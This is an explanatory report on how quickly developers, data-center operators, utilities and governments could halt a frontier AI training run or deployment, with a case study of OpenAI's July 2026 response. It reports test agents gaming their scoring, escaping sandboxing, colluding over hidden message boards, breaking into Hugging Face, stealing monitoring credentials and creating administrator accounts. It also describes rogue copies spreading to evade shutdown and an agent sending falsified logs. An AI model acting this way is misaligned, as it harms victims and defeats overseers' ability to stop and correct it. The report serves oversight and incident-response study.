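# Who can halt a frontier AI training run or deployment fastest

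## What counts as halting an AI model, and where does the time go?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and halting one means stopping the computers that train or run it. The company that made the model, the company that runs the data center, the utility that supplies the power, a government agency, or a judge could in principle bring this about. How fast they could act varies greatly, as two events in 2026 showed. In June, a letter from the US government led Anthropic to take two models offline the same evening. In July, OpenAI needed days to notice and fully stop one of its own models. Politicians now speak of an AI "kill switch". Perez (2026) objects in *The Law of Stop* that the phrase treats a legal and institutional problem as an engineering one. The problem, in Perez's view, is who may stop what, on what evidence, and who answers for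 it when the stop fails or comes too late.

### What has to stop

A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. A training run produces the weights, using many chips for weeks or months. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints, copies of the weights from which training can restart. Interrupting the run therefore loses only the work since the last checkpoint, and that checkpoint may already be a quite capable model.

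Deployment means running a finished model for users. Internal deployment is use by the developer's own staff and systems, and it can begin well before the public hears of the model. In both cases, the model usually runs as many copies on many machines. Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* in September 2026 that companies can turn off individual servers, but there is no single off switch.

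Stopping a model is also a matter of degree. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US House introduced in July 2026, would require developers to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system, according to the Office of Congressman Lieu, one of the sponsors. Only suspension and full shutdown count as halting, because a throttled model is still running.

An operator can also block a model's actions without halting the model. Perez points out that a model asked to send an email only produces a request, which an ordinary program with access to the email account carries out. Revoking the program's password, closing the account or cutting the connection blocks the action whatever the model produces. Halting the model can still leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent, and somebody has to stop each of these separately.

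Six kinds of actor affect how fast a model can be halted. The developer is the company that trains the model, including its executives and safety staff. The operator runs the cloud service or data center where the model runs, and may be the same company. An electricity supplier powers the data center. A chip maker designed the processors and has usually sold them to someone else. A regulator can order a halt if a statute covers the case, and a court can order or forbid one if someone asks it to.

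### The halt-time sum

Halt time runs from the start of the dangerous behavior to the moment the model has stopped. It has four parts:

halt time = time to notice + time to decide + time for the order to reach whoever has direct control + time to carry it out

In an invented case, a developer's AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, begins copying files out of a customer's network at 18:00 on a Friday. Monitoring software logs this, but nobody reads the log until 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours later. Engineers spend the next seven hours ruling out a false alarm and getting an executive to agree to a stop. The agent runs in another company's data center, and it takes two hours to find the right person there and convince them that the request is genuine. That person types a command, which takes a minute to stop the agent. The halt time is 72 hours and one minute. Having somebody on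 weekend duty read alerts within an hour would have saved at least 62 hours, compared with 59 seconds for a command that worked in one second.

The one-minute figure is realistic for a model in a known place. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the US research institute RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" because somebody can unplug a cable. He called doing the same globally almost impossible.

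There is less evidence on how long an order takes to reach the people who can carry it out. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* estimates that one developer would need "hours, days, or even longer" to reach the right people at another company and persuade them to shut a system down. ControlAI campaigns for kill switches and the range is a guess, though not an unreasonable one for two companies with no agreed channel between them.

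Rules can most directly shorten the time spent deciding. Axios reports that since the July incident, OpenAI has required the staff on duty to pause an activity when an automated monitor raises an alert, unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Under such a rule, the agent is stopped if staff can't decide, whereas before it would have carried on. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points to stock exchanges, which set in advance the level at which trading halts so that nobody has to decide during a panic.

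Without a rule of this kind, people may fail to use even the simplest stop device. Perez recounts an accident at a subway station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and the steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, which anyone was allowed to use, before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, somebody used the stop button within about two minutes. Riders were allowed to stop the escalator both times, so the campaign may explain the faster response, though two accidents cannot prove it.

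The four parts can overlap. A data-center technician can prepare the command while executives are still arguing, and an automatic cutoff can combine all four parts into one step. When parts overlap, the sum of their times is an upper limit on the total time.

### Keeping the model stopped

A halt that lasts ten minutes may be worth very little, and the sum doesn't account for what happens afterwards. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) splits the response to an escaped system into containment, which arrests the incident, and neutralization, which removes the threat. Lifting containment before neutralization is complete lets the incident resume. For an accidental failure, neutralization may only require disabling the mechanism that several agents used to coordinate. A system that works against its operators is harder to neutralize, because it may have left dormant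 copies on other devices that start up once the restrictions ease.

How hard this is depends on how much computing power the copies need. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026, *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*), so the places that could run a given model are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have trained it. A large training run is easier to keep stopped because few sites could resume it. Colgan and colleagues concede that cutting power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move to new machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order. After each move, people would have to detect the agent and issue an order again.

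With a cooperative developer, the problem mostly disappears because the developer leaves the model off. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) counts 18 days during which the two Anthropic models from June were offline worldwide.

### Authority, control and knowledge

Each part of the time it takes to halt a model depends on a different resource. Noticing a reason to halt requires knowledge of what the model is doing. Making a decision that binds others requires formal authority, the legal or contractual right to order a halt. Carrying out that decision requires direct control, the practical ability to stop the machines without anyone else's help. If one person had all three, no time would be spent passing the order along.

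In practice, different parties often hold the technical means to halt an AI system and the authority to do so. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, which means someone can monitor and stop the system, from institutional control, which means an identifiable person has the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should stop. Institutional control depends on technical control, which is of little use on its own. They describe an industry in which companies build systems and make the decisions, outside evaluators can examine systems and give warnings but cannot stop anything, and governments can regulate only within their borders. From a legal perspective, Perez similarly concludes that the party with the legal right to halt a system may lack the technical means, and that the party best placed to see the danger may lack both.

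Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which the three are almost completely separated. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on rented capacity in a shared data center. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations while sending the firm falsified logs. The firm has the right to stop its agent but doesn't know that it should. The original developer has no operational control over the adapted agent or the hardware. The data-center company could shut off the machines, but it would need a reason to suspect this customer. The people defending the victims' networks can see the intrusions but don't control any of the computers behind them. Part of this scenario has already happened. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, stopped an intrusion into its own systems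 without knowing that the agents were OpenAI's.

Perez also tried to count which resource is missing in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded about 1,400 incidents, and nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained in the analysis. Where a stop was possible but didn't happen, the missing resource depended on the type of harm. For informational, economic and societal harms, such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, it was mostly legal or institutional, meaning that someone had a practical way to intervene but nobody had clear authority to use it. For physical harms and for agents, it was mostly technical. Few of these incidents probably resembled a frontier developer losing control of its best model, so the percentages don't apply to that case, but they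 give a reason to doubt that one resource is the bottleneck everywhere.

### Where a system can be interrupted, and by whom

The most usable account of direct control over AI systems is *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 paper by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It divides control into "intervention levels", which run from the chips and buildings that an AI system needs up to the software and communications through which it acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", not necessarily the developer, who have technical control over the switch there and can carry out a shutdown order.

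At every level, the available actions range from narrow to broad. On the network, an owner can temporarily block a single internet address or cut the connections between many. In the physical infrastructure, an owner can disconnect one chip or an entire data center. Broad actions cause more collateral damage, but a narrow action works only if somebody knows what to target. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, a provider may be able to stop a criminal's misuse of a commercial model by restricting that user's access, while an agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may call for a combination of broader measures and coordination among several owners.

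They also list what an official would have to find out before issuing an order: where the incident originates, what the least disruptive action to end it is, who owns the mechanism, and how to reach them. These questions correspond to the parts of the halt-time sum. A further question, how to verify that the intervention worked, determines when the measured time ends.

Colgan and colleagues arrange much the same material as a ladder, from the most precise and cheapest response to the least precise and costliest. Detection is the bottom rung. The rungs above it are ways of stopping a system:

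| Action | Who can take it | What may defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials or disconnect voluntarily | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| Shut down the facility | Data-center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Force a network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, shared data centers | One missed path keeps the system connected |
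| Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power, or computers abroad |

Chip makers have no rung on this ladder. CSET's scheme, which goes down to the single chip, leaves room for them.

### Three situations and a claim

How fast any of these actors could halt a model depends first on whether the developer is willing and able to stop it. In situation A, the developer is both, and speed depends only on how long the four steps take. In situation B, the developer refuses, so somebody else must compel it or stop the model without its help. The developer may still know exactly what the model is doing and have a working switch. A developer can refuse without malice. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives "are just not aligned to use a kill switch", because a shutdown loses a company money and weakens its competitive position.

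In situation C, the developer has lost control of the model or of its own systems. Copies may be running elsewhere, or the model may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it. Definitions of "loss of control" vary in breadth. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Gruetzemacher follows, reserves the term for cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". RAND's definition, which Colgan and colleagues use, requires only that human oversight fail to constrain the system adequately, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Situation C follows the broader usage, so it includes cases where the developer regains control of an agent after a few days.

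Colgan and colleagues name four ways the earlier rungs of their ladder can fail. The developer may be unwilling to act (situation B), it may be unable to act (situation C), or the AI may have compromised its systems (also situation C). The fourth failure, which can occur in all three situations, is that people can't agree quickly enough that the system is out of control, so the time to decide grows without limit. A capable system could also cause these failures by deceiving or persuading the people in charge, so an incident may begin in situation A and end in C.

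The claim to test is that in an emergency, control of compute (the chips and the data centers that house them) matters more for speed than legal authority does. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) leans toward this view. It calls control over the actual use of AI hardware "paramount", and the measures it lists to build include kill switches in chips and limits on the links between chips. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

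The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act want the US Department of Homeland Security to have clear authority to order a private company to shut a model down, according to the German broadcaster DW. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, replies that lawmakers have left unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what would be shut off and when it would be justified.

A quick stop by a company that controls the machines but has no legal power over the model would support the claim, while a quick stop ordered by an official with no access to the servers would be evidence against it. If a developer had both the legal right and the machines but was still slow to stop the model, that would suggest it lacked the necessary knowledge.

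## How quickly can the machines themselves be stopped?

A halt takes seconds to carry out if the person ordering it controls all the machines involved. An engineer can usually stop an entire training run from a single point. But a deployed model has copies in many places, and the developer may not know where they all are.

### Stopping a training run

A large training run happens in steps. In each step, every chip processes its share of a batch of data and calculates how the weights should change. The chips then combine these changes over the network, update the weights and start the next step together. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a normal step at Meta takes about 20 seconds on roughly 100,000 GPUs, the type of processor that most developers use for AI. No chip can move on until the others have finished, so one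 failed process can leave thousands of healthy chips idle (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026, *Leto*).

The orderly way to stop a run is to cancel its job, the scheduling software's record of which chips work on what. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes a "terminate" command for this, as well as commands to start a run and to restart it from the last usable checkpoint. A technician in the building could also cut the network between the machines or switch one of them off, which is cruder but needs no access to the developer's software. If the chips work in strict lockstep, the others would get no further than the end of the current step, so the weights would stop changing within about 20 seconds.

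The machines might not stay stopped for long. Machines in a large cluster fail often, and developers have worked for years to shorten the interruptions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of an earlier generation of models, reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training, or about one every three hours. Only 47 were planned. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, and software handled all but three of the interruptions without significant help from staff.

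That software can't distinguish a cable pulled by a technician from one that has failed. Salpekar and colleagues describe a diagnostic tool that takes less than five seconds to look for the machine holding up a run. When Meta's engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. If a spare server is available, the run can replace the lost one and continue. The automatic relaunch in *K2-Horizon* responds only to the training loss, a measure of the model's errors, and has no guard against repeatedly resuming from the same checkpoint. A lasting halt therefore requires stopping the job and disabling whatever would restart it. Someone without access to the job software would have to keep enough machines off to prevent the run from resuming.

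### How long a restart takes

Published restart times show how much training time an interruption takes up and how soon a run could resume. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues put the failure rate at one every 18 minutes and a full restart at up to 10 minutes. A 10-minute restart would leave only eight minutes in every 18, or 44%, for training. Finding replacement chips can take five minutes if the job first releases all its chips, though spares on standby shorten this considerably. Reconnecting the chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart can take several minutes because the software has to prepare data and compile code again.

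Smaller runs recover faster. Kim and colleagues measured a recovery time of 88 seconds on 64 GPUs with a good existing method. Setting up and loading the checkpoint took 35 seconds, and redoing lost work took 53. Their own system keeps the run's state in memory and has a substitute process waiting beside each active one. It recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best methods they compared it with, but only from failures that leave the hardware usable.

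The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the US company Reflection AI published in November 2026, describes a 21.9-day run on 6,144 GPUs. The run spent 77% of its time productively, and when a training process failed, the whole job went back to the last checkpoint. So large runs still stop easily, and developers have strong commercial reasons to change that.

### Training across several buildings

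Meta has tested a design that lets a training run continue after some of its chips fail. Using 98,000 GPUs in four buildings, Salpekar and colleagues divided the chips into 12 groups, called replicas, each of which held a complete copy of the model and trained on its own share of the data. When they deliberately shut down one replica, the whole run stalled for about three minutes. That included a 60-second wait before the software classed the replica as failed, 45 seconds caused by a system that prevents abrupt changes in power use, and 45 seconds caused by a bug. The other 11 replicas then continued at their normal speed, and the run stalled for about another 100 seconds when the lost replica rejoined. The researchers calculate that this design would raise the share of time spent training from 44% to 80%.

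If Meta had spread the replicas evenly, each building would have housed three. Switching off one building would then remove a quarter of the chips and might leave the other nine replicas training. In small experiments on 256 GPUs, the researchers also removed three replicas at once, and the model's accuracy eventually returned to normal. They cite Google's statement that its Gemini training also continues with fewer chips after a local failure.

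The developer can still stop the run in every building by cancelling the job. But the operator or electricity supplier of a single building, who could once interrupt the whole run, may now only be able to slow it down. Even if three of the four buildings lost power, the fourth would still hold a complete copy of the weights. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system whose checkpoints can resume on a cluster with a different number of GPUs, so a developer wouldn't necessarily need an identical site to continue.

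### When the model acts during training

Reinforcement learning reduces the need for lockstep in a different way. In this stage of training, copies of the model attempt tasks such as writing software, and a separate part of the system, the trainer, adjusts the weights based on the results. Reflection AI used 10,500 GPUs for this stage of Beam and generated more than 100 million attempts in four weeks. The trainer and the copies didn't wait for each other, and when a machine running copies failed, the system recovered it locally without restarting everything.

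The reverse is also possible. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* describes RobustRL, a system in which the copies can continue generating output while the trainer restarts. In an emergency, the copies may well be the dangerous part, because they run code and use tools. Stopping only the trainer freezes the weights but leaves the copies running. Cancelling the job is enough only if the job includes the machines running the copies.

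### Stopping a model in use

When a customer uses a hosted model, their software sends a request with an access key, a password that identifies the account. A gateway checks the key and routes the request to a server with an available copy of the model. The developer can revoke one key, close the gateway to everybody, or shut down the model on each server. Revoking a key affects only that account. Closing the gateway stops new requests quickly, but servers may still be working on earlier ones.

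A server can be stopped without losing the work in progress. *ModelLess* (2026) describes a research system that can pause a copy of a model partway through its requests. The copy stops accepting new requests and finishes the current step of each one it is handling, then the software saves the progress of those requests before clearing the chip's memory. When the copy resumes, every request continues where it stopped. If the copy stays paused for 15 minutes, by default the system returns the requests to a queue, where another copy could presumably pick them up. Anyone using such a pause as a safety measure would therefore also have to pause the queue.

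Large providers run copies of a model in several regions, often on more than one company's cloud. If a data center fails, their routing software sends traffic elsewhere, just as training software replaces a broken server. Shutting down one data center is therefore likely to shift the model's work to another. A halt has to reach the gateway for every region and cloud, plus any internal route that lets the developer's staff use the model without going through a public gateway.

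An agent needs the model for each new decision, so closing access stops it at its next request, even if it has been working for days. But the program around the model often runs on the customer's machines, and it can carry on if the customer has set it up to fall back on another company's model. Some customers therefore want their own way to stop agents. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft unit that lets an operator halt one request, session or agent, or in an emergency a whole company's account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft's customers can use it on their own agents, but it doesn't stop the same model from running elsewhere.

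A customer who holds the weights and runs them on its own servers, or in its own cloud account, doesn't need to send requests to the developer, so the developer can't stop that copy at its gateway. The developer can ask the customer to stop, and may have a contract that requires it, but someone on the customer's side has to shut the model down.

| What is running | What someone must reach to halt it | Effect of switching off one site |
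|---|---|---|
| Training in strict lockstep | The job software, or any one machine that the run can't replace | Interrupts the whole run |
| Training with replicas in four buildings | The job software, or all four buildings | May only slow the run |
| Reinforcement learning | The trainer and every machine where copies act | May leave copies at work |
| Model hosted for customers | Every gateway, or the servers in every region and cloud | Moves requests elsewhere |
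| Customers' private copies | Each customer | Stops one customer's copy |
| Model with public weights | Every machine that holds a copy | Leaves all other copies running |

### What a pause costs

Whoever decides on a halt has to consider the cost of a false alarm. As a rough illustration, at $3.38 per chip-hour, a median rental price for Nvidia's H100 GPU in August 2026, 100,000 idle chips would cost $338,000 an hour, or about $8.1 million a day.

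Lost work comes on top. Meta's system usually saves a checkpoint to permanent storage every 100 steps, which at 20 seconds a step means every 33 minutes. A stop at a random moment would throw away half of that on average, about 17 minutes of computing worth $94,000. A 10-minute restart adds $56,000. A one-hour pause that turns out to be needless would therefore cost about $488,000:

$338,000 (idle hour) + $94,000 (lost work) + $56,000 (restart) = $488,000

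The price per chip is the weakest number here. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour in mid-October, while an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74. An idle day would cost $8.5 million at the first price and $6.6 million at the second. A developer that owns its chips pays no rent but still loses the use of them. Chips newer than the H100 generally cost more. For a model in use, the estimate also omits lost sales and disruption to customers, which may well exceed the cost of the chips.

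A one-hour stop costs about half a million dollars, which is a lot for an engineer on night duty to spend on a suspicion but little compared with the harm it might prevent. If a real incident would do $100 million of damage, the stop is worth its price once the chance of preventing that damage exceeds about one in 200. The lost hour would also be small beside the ordinary losses of a large run. Even with Meta's improved design, a run that trains 80% of the time loses nearly five hours a day to failures. A needless one-hour stop every day would cost about 6% of the daily rent. That would annoy management, and a monitor with so many false alarms would probably be switched off, but one such stop a month would hardly matter.

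Developers can also make a false alarm cheaper. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* mentions a training system, WeChat-YATT, that tries to save an extra checkpoint when its operator needs the chips for something else. Doing the same before a precautionary pause would avoid most of the $94,000 cost. In a real emergency, waiting for the checkpoint to save could be a mistake. Either way, the cost grows with every hour the pause lasts, so developers can stop more readily if they can investigate quickly and restart safely.

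### Copies that nobody has listed

All of this assumes that somebody knows where the model is, which is a fair assumption for training. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a set of proposals for an international ban on building superintelligence, notes that the largest AI data centers use as much power as a small city and are visible to satellites. As long as training a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips, governments could probably find every relevant site.

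Running the finished model takes far less hardware than training it. Beam has 501.3 billion weights, which take up about 500 gigabytes at one byte each. *K2-Horizon* describes a server with eight GPUs that have 141 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,128 in all, so the entire model fits on one machine. Reflection AI has also made Beam's weights public, so even if the company shut down every computer it uses, anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep running the model. A stolen copy of a secret model poses the same problem, and the thief also has a reason to hide it.

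An appendix to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a paper by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers this kind of emergency. It calls shutdown "relatively technically straightforward" while a system remains in data centers. The first task is to find the hardware, for example by tracing the system's internet address. In the optimistic case, the system has spread to a few data centers that are easy to locate and switch off. In the pessimistic case, many copies run on personal computers or on a botnet, a network of machines controlled without their owners' knowledge, and finding them all could be effectively impossible.

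The paper also rates data-center controls, including kill switches, "high" for readiness, meaning that they face no technological hurdles. It rates restrictions on consumer computers "low", the grade for measures that lack even working prototypes.

For a system that has spread widely, the appendix suggests research into shutting down parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, and cyberweapons that reach a great many machines. The researchers don't know whether any of these would work. Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (RAND, 2025) examines similar last resorts: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI tools for use against the rogue system. He chose options that the United States could in theory carry out alone, at short notice and with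 worldwide reach. The pulse and the internet shutdown would affect a vast number of unrelated computers, so deciding to use them would be very hard even if they could be carried out quickly.

Slowing a rogue system's spread is less drastic, and much of the work has to happen in advance. The appendix proposes that cloud providers, online financial services and freelance platforms check who their customers are, to make it harder for such a system to rent computers or earn the money to pay for them. It also suggests searching widely for security holes before the system can exploit them. None of these measures would stop a copy that is already running, but they could keep the system on few enough machines that someone could find them and switch them off.

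## How long did OpenAI take to stop its own model in July 2026?

OpenAI took eleven and a half days to notice that its agents were on the internet without permission, and another five and a half hours to begin stopping them. The company had full authority to end the test, which ran on its own infrastructure. Most of the delay came from not knowing what the agents were doing or not seeing why it mattered.

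The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks that each require an agent to find and exploit a software weakness. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it left out the safeguards that protect its commercial products. The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can also use, and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model carried out most of the attack. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. Some escaped the test environment through flaws in the software around it and broke into Hugging Face, which they had inferred might hold material about the test.

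The technical report that OpenAI published on August 26, 2026 gives the fullest timeline, with times in UTC. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They work for METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study dangerous behavior in AI systems, and they spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They looked mainly at what the agents did from July 7 to 13. OpenAI's response was outside their scope, so the times from July 19 onward come only from OpenAI.

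### Warnings before July 8

In late May, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent reach the internet when it should have had no access, and use an improvised message board that agents had set up in an internal service that supplies software packages. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from one another. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

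On June 27, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning of machines in the research environment. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package service both to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI's report doesn't give their reasons, but they may have considered network scanning normal in a test of hacking ability. However, the agents had gained administrator access to the package service the evening before, and they kept it for more than a week.

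The agents' traffic overloaded the service, which went down late on July 4. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 the next day and found signs of a takeover, including an administrator account that no employee had created. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 on July 6, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. On July 7, OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests.

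Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on July 8, at most about a day after the restart. The responders had closed the route they knew about, but the agents still had impossible tasks and a shared service they could use to work on them. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Staff elsewhere in the company had seen the board in May and again in June. In Gruetzemacher's terms, OpenAI lifted containment before neutralizing the threat, because the people who approved the restart thought they were dealing with a broken service.

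### Hugging Face stopped the attack first

The agents had a new message board by the evening of July 8. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents that used it over the next five days to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked so that they could fool it.

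At 04:38 on Saturday, July 11, one of Hugging Face's servers returned confidential data to an agent for the first time. By 16:07, agents were running their own commands there. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 servers.

Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on July 9 and 14:14 on July 13. The early actions took place on other companies' systems, where the agents prepared the attack. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of the actions took place on July 11, and the last one came after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access. Hugging Face took 57 hours and 36 minutes to end the activity on its own systems,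 measured from the first leak of data to the last action.

Hugging Face seems to have divided its time quite differently from OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If that is right, Hugging Face noticed the attack within hours and spent most of the time getting the intruder out. The line between detection and removal may have been less clear in practice, since noze's summary says that several security tools produced signals during the attack but nobody prioritized them correctly or combined them. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

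Hugging Face's response may not fully explain the decline in activity. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time early on July 12, for reasons the researchers don't know. Still, some agents were active against Hugging Face until the following afternoon, and its staff had to close the flaws, rebuild the affected machines and replace the stolen credentials.

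None of this halted the model. The agents ran on OpenAI's machines, and between July 13 and 19 they turned to OpenAI's internal networks. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributes the attack only to an autonomous agent system. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but didn't yet know to call OpenAI.

### How OpenAI found out

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 on July 19, OpenAI's security monitoring tool flagged unusual use of accounts connected with the package service. This was five days, 21 hours and 49 minutes after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

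The agents' later activity against OpenAI's own systems set off the alert, not the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped after leaving Hugging Face, OpenAI might have learned of the intrusion only when Hugging Face traced it back. Hugging Face's investigation did turn up a clue, the network name of OpenAI's package service.

By OpenAI's account, the two companies linked the alert to the attack on July 20. While investigating the alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Willison (2026) gives the same sequence in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in August.

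Reuters dates the discovery slightly earlier and gives the alert a smaller role. Tom's Hardware, relaying Reuters in *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community*, reports that after Hugging Face made the attack public, investigators searching internal logs on the weekend of July 18–19 found proof that an agent had escaped. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, citing Reuters and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, adds that the two companies weren't in touch until about July 20. That conflicts with the July 17 inquiry, unless Wolf wasn't counting a routine question from a customer. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that its reports contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify any.

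The two accounts are partly compatible, since July 19 was the Sunday of that weekend and an alert would naturally send staff to the logs. They differ on whether OpenAI's monitoring worked, though late, or the victim's announcement prompted the search. This makes little difference to the halt time because, on OpenAI's timeline, responders began stopping the test on July 19, before they knew it was connected to Hugging Face.

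### From the alert to a complete stop

Responders began ending the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37 on July 19, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. OpenAI's report gives no separate time for the decision or the order. Staff probably spent some of that time working out which of many tests had caused the alert, since they linked it to ExploitGym only later.

Meanwhile, at 14:43, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. By 15:59 they had full control of a machine that the package service ran on, and at 16:48 an agent created a new administrator account. OpenAI deleted that account at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after it had begun stopping the runs.

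Besides ending the runs, responders shut down six groups of programs that the agents had started, disabled 311 storage areas that the agents used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts during the first hours of July 20. By the end of the day, OpenAI had blocked anyone from launching ExploitGym.

Stopping the model itself took longer. By July 23, the day the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced, all work involving the research model's family had reportedly stopped, and OpenAI had locked away the weights. Yet the company stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives on July 25. Either the earlier stop was incomplete or the later one covered more. OpenAI (2026) said in a July 28 update to its announcement that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model. A day later, staff found another checkpoint from the same family still in use, with little traffic,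 and shut it down.

OpenAI probably spent part of the six days between July 19 and 25 deciding what to halt rather than carrying out the halt, since it seems to have stopped one test first and then stopped more as it learned more. The ten days it took to find the leftover checkpoint are harder to excuse, because the checkpoint was on OpenAI's own systems. Even a developer with full control of its machines needs an up-to-date list of where its models are running.

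### Which part took longest

The choice of starting point matters. July 8 is the most natural one, because agents then regained internet access that OpenAI had tried to take away. Measured from there, the halt-time sum looks like this:

| Part of the halt time | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | July 8, 00:06: agents reach the internet | July 19, 12:03: alert | 275 h 57 min |
| Decide and pass on the order | July 19, 12:03 | July 19, 17:37: responders begin stopping runs | 5 h 34 min |
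| Carry out: block the test | July 19, 17:37 | July 20 | At most 30 h 23 min |
| Carry out: stop the research model everywhere | July 19, 17:37 | July 25 | 5 to 6 days |
| Carry out: stop the leftover checkpoint | July 19, 17:37 | July 29 | 9 to 10 days |

The last three rows overlap, so any total can include only one of them. Responders began stopping runs after 281 hours and 31 minutes, and noticing took 98% of that time. If the halt is counted as ending on July 25, the total is 17 to 18 days, and noticing took about two thirds of it. If the leftover checkpoint is included, noticing still took slightly more than half.

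If the count starts at the first leak of Hugging Face's data on July 11, the time to notice drops to eight days and seven hours, which is still 97% of the time until responders began to act. Carrying out the halt took longer than noticing only if the count starts at the leak and runs until the last checkpoint on July 29.

News reports give different figures because they measure different periods. The Wall Street Journal's figure of ten days covers the time from the intrusion until OpenAI told Hugging Face who was responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, says OpenAI didn't know of the breach for a week, which is about right if counted from the breach's end.

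A more serious objection is that OpenAI's responders already knew on June 27 that agents in this test were exchanging messages and using an internal service to reach other machines, and they chose not to stop the run. If halt time starts then, the decision accounts for most of it, because 22 days passed before OpenAI began the stop that lasted, with an interruption of about two days for repairs. It seems fair to count July separately, since the route to the internet that month was new. But the people who restarted the tests on July 7 might have waited if they had known what their colleagues had seen. The halt-time sum doesn't account for a warning that reaches one team but not the people handling the next incident.

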